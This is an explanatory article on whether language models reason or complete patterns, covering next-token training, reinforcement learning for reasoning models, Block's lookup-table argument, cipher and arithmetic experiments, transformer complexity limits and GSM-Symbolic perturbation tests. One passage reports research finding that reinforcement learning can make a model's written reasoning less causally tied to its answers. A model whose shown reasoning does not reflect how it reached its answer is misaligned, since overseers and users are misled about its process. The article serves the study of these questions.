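# Whether language models reason or complete patterns, and whether causal tools or interpretability can make their reasoning trustworthy

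## What would it mean for a language model to reason rather than complete patterns?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large language models, and people use them for work that seems to call for reasoning, such as writing software and mathematical proofs. Critics say the models complete patterns instead. They mean that a model produces an answer because it resembles material from its training, without using any procedure that would also work on unfamiliar cases.

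Both sides can cite recent evidence. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts an OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, with work from the Santa Fe Institute in which similar models did well on carefully designed reasoning puzzles by exploiting surface shortcuts. A model could reach a correct answer by reasoning or by completing patterns, so the dispute is about how it gets there.

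### How a model produces an answer

Suppose a user types "47 + 38 =". Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or groups of digits, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*), each layer mixes in information from other tokens and then transforms the result. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. They change with every input, while the parameters, which determine how each layer transforms what it receives, stay fixed after training. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with eight billion parameters, small by current standards, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, according to *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali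 text classification*.

After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next. Training works on the same probabilities. Developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and adjust the parameters to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta)$$

where x_t is the token at position t, x_{<t} is everything before it and θ stands for the parameters. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the total; at one in a hundred it adds 4.6. This is next-token prediction.

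Addition is awkward for a language model because it writes from left to right. In 37 + 48 = 85, the first digit of the answer is 8 only because 7 + 8 carries a 1 into the tens column, so a model that answers immediately must account for the carry before it has written anything. If it first writes "7 + 8 = 15, carry the 1", those tokens become part of its input and make the remaining step easier. Such intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Quanta Magazine dates the technique to 2022, when researchers found that models did better on simple logic and arithmetic if the prompt contained worked examples or just asked for step-by-step thinking.

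Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, produce such text without the prompt, because developers train them further by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual scheme. The model writes its reasoning and a final answer, a program extracts the answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Training makes rewarded outputs more probable. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, applied this scheme to a model that had seen no demonstrations of reasoning at this stage of training. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it began to check its work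 and try alternative approaches. The reward put no constraint on the reasoning text, which was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

Researchers disagree about what this training adds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared trained models with their base models, allowing many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. It concluded that the base models could already produce every reasoning path the trained models used, and could solve some problems that the trained models no longer could. On this view, reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent but doesn't create new ones.

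In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a small base model and its trained counterpart side by side on 120 AIME problems to find where training changes the model's choices. They let the base model write nearly everything and inserted the trained model's token only where the two models' most probable next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 10.00% to 18.44%, close to the trained model's 19.32%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" alone raised accuracy from 10.00% to 13.23%. But the 4% figure is a poor measure of how much the changed choices matter, because each inserted token alters everything written after it, and the hybrid's responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

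Some evidence from artificial tasks suggests that more than selection is involved. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, after removing the solution pattern A/B + C and all related longer patterns from the training set. After reinforcement learning, the model produced the missing patterns. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models trained only on three-step combinations of simple operations were tested on unseen combinations of two to eight steps. Those trained with reinforcement learning scored about 40 points higher on average than those that had only imitated worked examples.

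The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. In the Countdown study, the base model could already write the withheld patterns, but it very rarely did so on the puzzles that needed them. Knowing when a step applies is a large part of solving a problem. Whether to call learning this a new ability or better use of an old one is partly a choice of words.

### From stored answers to a general procedure

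"Recall" and "reasoning" are the ends of a range. Four useful points along it are a stored answer, a filled-in template, a collection of partial rules and a general procedure.

A multiplication table is a set of stored answers. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) notes that a table running to 12 × 12 cannot supply 13 × 12. A template, by contrast, has gaps that accept new material. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 psychiatrist program, which searched the user's sentence for keywords. Any remark containing "father" could draw the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" In arithmetic, a template would let a system that has stored 47 + 38 = 85 answer a question about 47 apples and 38 more, or about the same numbers of coins.

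Partial rules go further because they respond to the features of a case even if that case was never stored. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls what models do "approximate retrieval". Quanta Magazine reports that he places it between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. Yetman illustrates the idea with a toy translator that sorts English words by their letter pairs. The word "kitty" is new to the translator but shares most of its pairs with "kitten", so the translator correctly outputs *chaton*. It would also output *chaton* for "kit". Yetman adds that such a system already relies on learned representations of its input, so approximate retrieval is different from looking up entries in a plain table.

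A general procedure works for every case of a kind. The differences are easiest to see with 47 + 38.

A lookup table covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, and the one for 47 and 38 is 85.

Rules of thumb can match the table with far less storage. One hundred rules give the last digit of the sum from the last digits of the two numbers, so 7 and 8 give 5. Another 400 rules give the sum's rough size, one for each pair of bands when the numbers from 0 to 99 are divided into twenty bands of five. A number from 45 to 49 plus a number from 35 to 39 is between 80 and 88. The only number in that range ending in 5 is 85.

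The carrying procedure adds the columns from right to left. The first column is 7 + 8 = 15, which gives 5 with 1 carried, and the next is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.

All three methods agree on this sum and on the other 9,999 as well. No test confined to numbers below 100 can separate them by their answers. Longer sums can:

| Method | 47 + 38 | 147 + 38 | 4,726 + 3,815 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 85 | no entry | no entry |
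| Rules of thumb | 85 | ends in 5, size unknown | ends in 1, size unknown |
| Carrying | 85 | 185 | 8,541 |

A language model always outputs something, so the gaps in this table would produce wrong answers, and the kind of wrong answer is informative. Suppose the rules of thumb included a coarser one for large numbers: a number in the 4,700s plus one in the 3,800s lies between 8,500 and 8,698. Twenty numbers in that interval end in 1. A system with only these rules would get the first and last digits right and guess the middle ones.

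Carrying also depends on memory, since it requires knowing the hundred sums of two single digits. It is general because the same step applies to every column, however many there are. One error doesn't show that the procedure is missing, because a person who knows how to carry can still make a mistake when adding fifty-digit numbers.

### What counts as reasoning

Which of these methods count as reasoning depends on the definition. In the everyday sense, as Quanta Magazine describes it, reasoning means reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from one another. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, who described reasoning as manipulating symbols to get from premises to conclusions. The paper adds that robust reasoning should still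 work when a problem is presented differently, and tests this by scrambling the text of competition questions while leaving the mathematics unchanged. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whatever people call that.

The lookup table has no intermediate steps, so it fails the everyday definition of reasoning, but it is perfectly reliable within its range. Carrying counts as reasoning whether the standard is steps or reliability. The rules of thumb give two true premises, "the sum ends in 5" and "the sum lies between 80 and 88", and 85 follows from them, so anyone who defines reasoning by its steps ought to count this. Someone who asks for reliability will accept it up to 99 and reject it at 147. In much of the dispute about language models, one side similarly points to valid steps and the other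 to where they fail. The useful questions are how far a model's method extends and what happens at its limit.

Block argued that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is intelligent. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. That view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block supposed that the conversation lasts an hour. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, so programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's side is sensible. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin A, B, C. The machine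 has a sensible reply to everything but, Block wrote, "the intelligence of a toaster". The cleverness in its replies is the programmers'. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends in part on the process that produces it.

The obvious objection to Block's machine is that it would be too large to build. Block put the number of strings at around 10^1500, more than there are particles in the universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) counts 10^400 entries for a conversation of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, and concludes that no physical table could hold them. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) presents a paper titled "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines". Block replied that he was refuting a definition, and that any logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition, however large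 it is. *Behaviorism and psychologism* makes a different objection, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence.

Block's reply works against a definition, but it gives much less reason to suspect that real systems use a lookup table. A model with billions of parameters cannot store 10^400 replies, so one that converses sensibly on arbitrary subjects is not running Block's list. It could still lack a general procedure. Block himself suggested that a modest set of stored conversations "plus a bag of tricks" like Weizenbaum's might do as well as most people, and five hundred rules were enough to reproduce a table of 10,000 sums without error. Behavioural tests can expose such rules by including cases the rules don't cover, but those cases are hard to find when nobody knows exactly what a model saw in training. The alternative is to examine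 the computation itself.

### Answers, written steps and internal processes

How much of this matters to a user depends on what the user wants to trust. The user can check the answer 85 with a calculator and verify written steps such as "7 + 8 = 15, carry the 1" line by line. But the model might have reached 85 by some other route and then written the steps because sums usually come with them. The answer and the steps would both be correct, and the user still couldn't tell from them how the model's internal process would handle the next sum.

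Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured whether small models' written reasoning influences their answers and whether it is sufficient for an outside reader to reach a conclusion. To test influence, they cut each chain of thought short at successive points and recorded how much the probability of the final answer changed. To test sufficiency, they deleted explicit mentions of the answer and checked whether a second model drew the same conclusion from the remaining steps with and without seeing the question. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy, but across 40 tasks, influence declined in 19 and sufficiency declined in 17. Either property can occur without the other, so reasoning that is easy to follow may have no effect on the answer.

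For some purposes, a correct answer is enough. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute gave Quanta Magazine the example of AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures. Scientists use it even though it works through statistical associations that nobody can spell out. That is sensible when each result is easy to verify. When results are hard to verify, past correct answers justify confidence in the next one only if the process that produced them also works in the new case. This is why Mitchell wants "the right answer for the right reason".

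The word "causal" has two main uses in this debate. Causal reasoning is reasoning about causes and effects in the world, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure or whether the patients who take it were healthier to begin with. In a causal experiment on a model, a researcher intervenes on the model, for example by altering an activation or by cutting off the chain of thought as Yu and colleagues did, and sees whether the output changes. (Jurafsky and Martin record a third, unrelated sense, in which "causal" language modelling means predicting text from left to right.) A researcher can run a causal experiment on a model while it adds 47 and 38, a task that involves no causal reasoning. A model may also answer a question about the drug correctly without reasoning about causes, if the trial results were in its training data and it memorized them.

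## Does training on next-token prediction imply pattern completion?

Much of the case that language models complete patterns rather than reason rests on their training. Critics argue that because a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, it can only have learned which pieces of text tend to follow which. To reach that conclusion, they must infer how the trained model works from what training rewards, and they have done so in several ways.

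### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding) that a system trained only on linguistic form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". Form includes marks on a page, bytes and the movements of speech. In lecture slides, Bender (2024) described meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. Bender and Koller take that something to be what a speaker intends to communicate.

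Their thought experiment has two English speakers stranded on separate islands, exchanging messages by undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It handles small talk well, and it can even respond to news of a home-made coconut catapult by sending the kind of reply that earlier inventions drew. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

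The argument needs three premises: the training data contain only form, meaning relates form to something that isn't in the data, and nobody can learn a relation by seeing only one side of it. The third is doubtful, because people who know about bears wrote the text, and their knowledge shapes which words they put together. Bender accepts that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, but thinks this amounts to nothing like understanding. An octopus that had overheard a hundred accounts of bear attacks could still give good advice, whether or not it understood the advice.

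Even if the argument is sound, it may not matter much for reasoning. You can carry a 1 when adding 47 and 38 without knowing what is being counted, so an octopus that overheard enough sums might learn to add. Bender and Koller disagreed in an appendix to *Climbing towards NLU*. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the words "Three plus five equals", and argued from its failures that the problem was beyond any pure language model, which they defined as a system trained only to predict strings. That prediction failed when language models learned to do arithmetic. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned from text and example answers alone, and it solved at least 80% of problems like (7 − 4) × 7.

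*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender and other researchers, gave the critique its popular name. In a line that stuck, quoted in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, it describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". The 2021 paper also claims that models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form. This excludes less than it seems to, because carrying in addition manipulates digits, and a formal proof manipulates symbols in a way anyone can check without knowing what they stand for. The word "haphazardly" would exclude such procedures, but it makes a claim about mechanism that the absence of meaning from text doesn't establish.

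### Errors that follow probability

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, start from the same training objective and draw predictions that experiments can test. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction.) A model looks for the most probable output given its input, and by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output})$$

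The last factor is how probable the output is as text on its own. It shouldn't matter on a task with exactly one right answer, because the other factor is zero for every wrong answer. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exact, and any error allows the output's own probability to influence the answer.

A model decoding a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, can write a likely word instead of the correct one. Rot-13, a shift of thirteen places that is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers, turns "chanted" into "punagrq" and "changed" into "punatrq". Suppose a model is given "punagrq" and assigns those letters a probability of 0.9 if the original word was "chanted" and 0.1 if it was "changed". If "changed" is also a hundred times as likely in that sentence, the relative scores are 0.9 for "chanted" (0.9 × 1) and 10 for "changed" (0.1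 × 100), so the model writes "changed". GPT-4 made this mistake with a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons". When a plausible word in a sentence was replaced with a less plausible one in this way, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the more plausible version more often than the correct one.

Across 11 tasks and five models, McCoy and colleagues found the effects they had predicted. GPT-4 decoded rot-13 correctly 51% of the time when the decoded sentence was probable and 13% when it was improbable. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it wasn't. Models also did better on common tasks. They were better at computing (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than (7/5)x + 31, which is no harder but has no everyday use.

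The clearest evidence against a general procedure is how GPT-4's accuracy varied with the shift. A general procedure would work as well for moving letters back twelve places as thirteen. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in web text, and below 3% on each of the other 22. Its wrong answers were often famous lines; in one case it decoded a sentence about a university professor as "To be or not to be". Its tendency to give probable answers is weaker evidence, because a model with a general procedure could still write "changed" instead of "chanted" if it read individual letters unreliably. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, so training on the same objective evidently led to different methods in different models.

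In most of these tests, McCoy and colleagues asked models to answer directly. When they prompted GPT-4 to work step by step, its accuracy on ciphers rose, but both effects remained. They claim only that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models cannot do them. Their earlier preprint, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), adds that their view makes models more impressive in one respect, because it is remarkable that a next-word predictor can decode rot-13 at all.

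In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for reasoning removes these effects, using the preview version of OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, but the gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words, which people rarely do, with 99.9% accuracy. Scores this high could hide a difference, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It also did worse on rot-12 than on rot-13 when the hidden sentence was less probable.

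o1 used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even where its accuracy was the same. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that rare tasks are still harder for it. It may also count in favour of reasoning. A person who knows a cipher by heart decodes it faster than one who has to work it out, and on acronyms o1 nearly always got there. Akshara Prabhakar and colleagues, whose study of step-by-step decoding The Decoder reported in 2024, found signs of both processes in GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1. Accuracy depended on how probable the answer was and on what the models had absorbed in training, but also on how many intermediate steps the task took. A dependence on the number of steps is what one would expect from a procedure in which every step can go wrong.

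### From the objective to the mechanism

The training loss gives a reason to expect models to learn procedures in some places and shortcuts in others. Suppose the training text contains "4,726 + 3,815 = 8,541". A model with only the rules of thumb from the previous section could narrow the answer to twenty numbers. If it spread its probability evenly over them, the answer would add log 20, or about 3.0, to the loss. If the model carried digits correctly, the answer would add almost nothing. A model therefore has to compute the answer to predict it well, and the same is true of any worked solution in which each line follows from the ones before.

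How much a model gains from learning to carry depends on how often long sums occur in its training data. If they are rare, carrying hardly lowers the total loss, and the model may do better to use its parameters for something else. Below 100, the rules of thumb are as accurate as carrying, so both give the same loss. The objective can therefore reward learning a general procedure for a common task but add little loss when the model lacks one for a rare task. This would fit GPT-4's success on rot-13 and failure on rot-12.

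Kelly (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, argues that the training objective constrains a model's internal organisation, but that quite different organisations could satisfy it. The argument draws on David Marr, who studied vision and held that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels: the problem it solves, the representations and procedures it uses, and the physical machinery that runs them. "Pattern matching" fairly describes the problem that training sets, but leaves the procedures almost entirely open. Kelly compares it to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why rivers form the drainage systems they do.

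Kelly doesn't conclude that models reason as people do. Training preserves the patterns in what people wrote but loses the connection between each claim and the evidence its writer had for it. A model can therefore write "trials have shown" because arguments often contain those words, without referring to any particular trial. Even a model that follows valid procedures could do this.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also describes a confusion of levels. It argues that people predict their next sensory input at the same level of description at which a language model predicts tokens. None of this shows that the training objective is irrelevant. McCoy and colleagues compare it to evolution. People get back pain from walking upright on a spine that evolved from one suited to walking on four legs. One can predict the back pain from that history, but not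 how people walk. Likewise, the training objective helped predict where GPT-4 would make errors, but not that Claude 3 would handle rare shifts.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, defend the opposing view that models' outputs only look like inference. They discuss abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to a likely cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. A model may give the same explanation, but on their account it does so because its training text contains many human explanations. It answers "Neil Armstrong" when asked who first walked on the Moon because that is the most common continuation. A request to think step by step leads it to produce text in the style of a worked solution, which is associated with correct answers in the training data. In their view, the model never tests its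 explanations against the world.

The Armstrong example suits Floridi and colleagues' case because that sentence appears so often in the training text. A sum that nobody has written down has no most common continuation, so the model has to get its probabilities some other way. A calculator that gave probability 1 to each correct digit would also be a next-token predictor. So sampling from a probability distribution doesn't show whether a model inferred anything to produce that distribution. Their argument about testing is stronger, because a model working alone has only its input and its parameters. However well it reasons from them, it cannot check whether the lawn is wet.

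Goldstein and Levinstein (*Philosophy of AI*) distinguish and reject two claims that critics often conflate: that models don't represent the world because they learned only to predict words, and that memorization and shallow shortcuts fully explain their behaviour. A behavioural experiment could support only the claim about shortcuts.

### What a transformer can compute before it writes

Even if accurate prediction calls for a procedure, the network must be capable of running it. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have proved limits on what transformers can run. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) they considered a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input. It has a fixed number of layers, and the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They showed that a circuit of constant depth can do anything such a transformer can. The circuit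 may get wider as the input gets longer, but the number of operations that have to wait for one another stays the same. (The circuits belong to a class called TC⁰, whose gates can check whether enough of their inputs are switched on.)

Addition is within this limit, although schoolchildren learn it as a chain of steps. A column receives a carry if some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to at least 9. A network could check this for all columns at once. Decoding a shift cipher is even easier, since each letter can be decoded separately. The depth of the network therefore cannot explain GPT-4's failure on rot-12.

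Suppose a model must work out the final order of five cups in a row after a list of instructions such as "swap the first and the fourth". There are 120 possible orders, and the effect of each swap depends on the order that the previous ones left. Nobody knows how to work out the result of an arbitrarily long list in a fixed number of layers, and a widely held conjecture in complexity theory implies that it can't be done. If the conjecture holds, every transformer that answers immediately will fail once the list is long enough. A model that writes down the new order after every swap avoids the problem because it handles only one swap at a time.

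In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal show that how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens depends on how many it can write. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, including the one that tracks the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial in the length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The last two results assume small changes to the standard architecture.

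The limits in these theorems apply to every model that fits the assumptions, however it was trained. But they apply as inputs grow without bound, so a deep network may still handle every list of swaps that a user would type. The positive results show only that suitable parameters exist. They don't show that next-token prediction or reinforcement learning will find them, or that a trained model uses the tokens it writes for this computation.

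### Retrieval and procedures in the training data

Kambhampati bases his idea of approximate retrieval on what models are likely to learn. He told Quanta Magazine that there is "no extra magic" in reasoning models. He thinks that, given how developers train them, guessing a solution is much easier for them than first describing how to reach it. He compares the intermediate tokens to words that people mumble to jog their memory. Once added to the input, the tokens make a good answer more probable, but they needn't describe a valid route to it. His experiments with altered reasoning traces are meant to support this. He attributes the progress in mathematics and programming to software's ability to check the results. Training can then supply ever more examples of what successful steps look like, and the model combines them into something plausible. In his LLM-Modulo proposal, external checkers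 accept or reject a model's suggestions.

Kambhampati calls this a working hypothesis. It is hard to test because "approximate" sets no limit on how distant the retrieved material may be. Even a model that retrieved the carrying step and applied it correctly to every column would fit the hypothesis, although it would be doing addition. The hypothesis is more informative if it implies that answers depend on particular documents that resemble the question.

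Ruis and colleagues tested for that kind of dependence. The direct way would be to remove a document from the training data, train the model again and see whether its answer became less probable. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so they estimated the effect with influence functions, a technique from statistics:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{T} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x, \theta^*)$$

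Here x is a document, θ* is the trained parameters, and f measures how probable the answer is under the model. The right-hand gradient gives the direction in which training on the document shifts the parameters. The matrix H describes how strongly the rest of the training data constrains that shift, and the left-hand gradient converts the resulting shift into a change in the answer's probability. H is too large to compute for a network of this size, so the researchers approximated it. They also left the attention components, which move information between tokens, out of the calculation.

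They scored 5 million documents for their influence on the responses of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the name and height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions required both models to find the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one solved linear equations. The scores covered the whole response, including the written steps.

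For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, they contained it twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Lower-ranked documents in the sample did contain such answers. A keyword search of the sample found results of intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

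The documents that most influenced the models' answers to reasoning questions tended to show how to solve the problem. Code or mathematics for calculating a slope appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. There was no such overlap for most factual questions or for most control questions, which looked like the reasoning problems but required no reasoning.

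Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were drawing on procedural knowledge, meaning descriptions and demonstrations of how to do something. They acknowledge that the models might instead have relied on documents so rare that the study's sample of the training data missed them, but they think this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers. The study covered only kinds of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time, and a document's influence rarely carried over from one kind to another.

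*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models first on abstract, structured data with no ordinary subject matter, and then on standard collections of language, code or mathematics. Starting with the abstract data improved the later training, which is some evidence that a model can learn procedures for manipulating information separately from the content it applies them to.

Ruis and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that models look up stored answers to such questions. They are much weaker evidence against approximate retrieval as Kambhampati describes it, because he expects models to draw on examples of what the steps look like, and many of the influential documents were such examples. A model might take the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) from its training as a template, fill in the new numbers and then subtract using rules of thumb that fail on larger numbers. The same documents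 could be the most influential ones for a model that subtracts by a general method.

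## Do small changes to a question break the answer?

A general procedure for addition gives the right total whether the question is about apples or oranges, whether the numbers are 47 and 38 or 52 and 29, and whether or not the question mentions that the basket is green. Researchers can therefore take a question that a model answers correctly, change something that wouldn't make such a procedure fail, and see whether the model still answers correctly.

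It is hard to change a question without also changing its difficulty or meaning. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and an added clause that seems irrelevant can alter what the question means. Much of the dispute about these tests is over whether the changes were as harmless as the researchers assumed.

### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It started from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics questions that need only the four basic operations. The collection is public, so models may have seen its questions and answers in training. The researchers turned 100 of the questions into templates, with gaps for names and numbers and with conditions that kept the answers sensible (whole numbers, for instance). They generated 50 versions of each question, which made 50 parallel exams of 100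 questions, and gave them to 25 models. The prompt contained eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step solutions.

The exams differed only in names and numbers, but scores varied between them, by more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the model's scores on the new versions, as expected if some of the originals had leaked into the training data. But the average drop was often small, and GPT-4o's score hardly fell.

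The researchers also lengthened the questions. One template asks for the price of a phone call that costs $0.60 a minute and less after ten minutes. The longer versions add a further price cut after 25 minutes, and then a discount on bills above $10. In a last experiment they added a clause that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models:

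| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The relevant clauses are weak evidence because they make the question harder for any solver. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that accuracy fell faster with each added clause. Gemma 2 9B lost 14% of its correct answers with the first extra clause and 39% of the remainder with the second. The two proportions would be equal if every clause carried the same risk of error, but the researchers acknowledge that some clauses are harder than others. For example, the discount on the phone bill requires a comparison as well as a multiplication.

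The irrelevant clauses caused the largest drops in accuracy and drew most of the publicity. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Showing models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause helped some weaker models a good deal, but didn't repair the drop in the stronger models tested. Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data, where a remark about some of the fruit is often a cue to subtract.

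### Was the drop real?

Fifty versions of one question are not fifty independent pieces of evidence. If a model finds the phone-call question hard, it'll probably find all fifty hard. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with a method that allows for this. For each model they fitted

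$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_q$$

where V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original question, u_q is the difficulty of template q, and the logit turns a probability into log-odds. The coefficient β₁ then measures the effect of changing names and numbers. To see how far it depended on the particular questions, they refitted the equation 2,000 times on random resamples of the templates.

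The change was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models. That count isn't corrected for testing 20 models at once, and at the usual threshold chance alone would produce about one significant result. Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. They scored each question for this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, so a question containing 10 and 1,000 scores 1 + 3 = 4. When they included the score in the equation, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

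With only 100 original questions, a fall of a few points is hard to distinguish from chance, so a non-significant result doesn't rule out a real drop. Larger numbers also don't explain every case. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the individual calculations in Gemma 2 9B's solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. In a solution with four calculations, that difference would account for about 2 points of the model's 8-point drop. In their own analysis, Długosz and colleagues also found that larger numbers weren't this model's problem.

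They argue that arithmetic slips shouldn't count as failures of reasoning. That is fair when testing whether a model can read a problem and choose the right operations, but less fair when testing whether it has a general procedure for performing them, because longer numbers distinguish carrying digits from using rules of thumb.

Długosz and colleagues varied the prompt and found signs that different models failed for different reasons, though they present these reasons as hypotheses. With the small model phi-2, the drop in accuracy disappeared when the model wrote a Python program to do the calculation, which suggests that it was weak at arithmetic. With gemma-2b, the drop disappeared when the worked examples listed the given quantities before solving, so that model may have been losing track of what each number referred to. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which the researchers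 found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had already answered earlier critics of their statistics. They conceded that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argue that a reasoner who has solved a question should solve it every time when only the names change, which Gemma 2 9B did not do. This is a better argument than the average drop because it needs no comparison with questions that may have leaked, but it requires a reasoner never to slip. They believe that people would vary very little on such questions, but they present this as an assumption.

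### Were the irrelevant clauses irrelevant?

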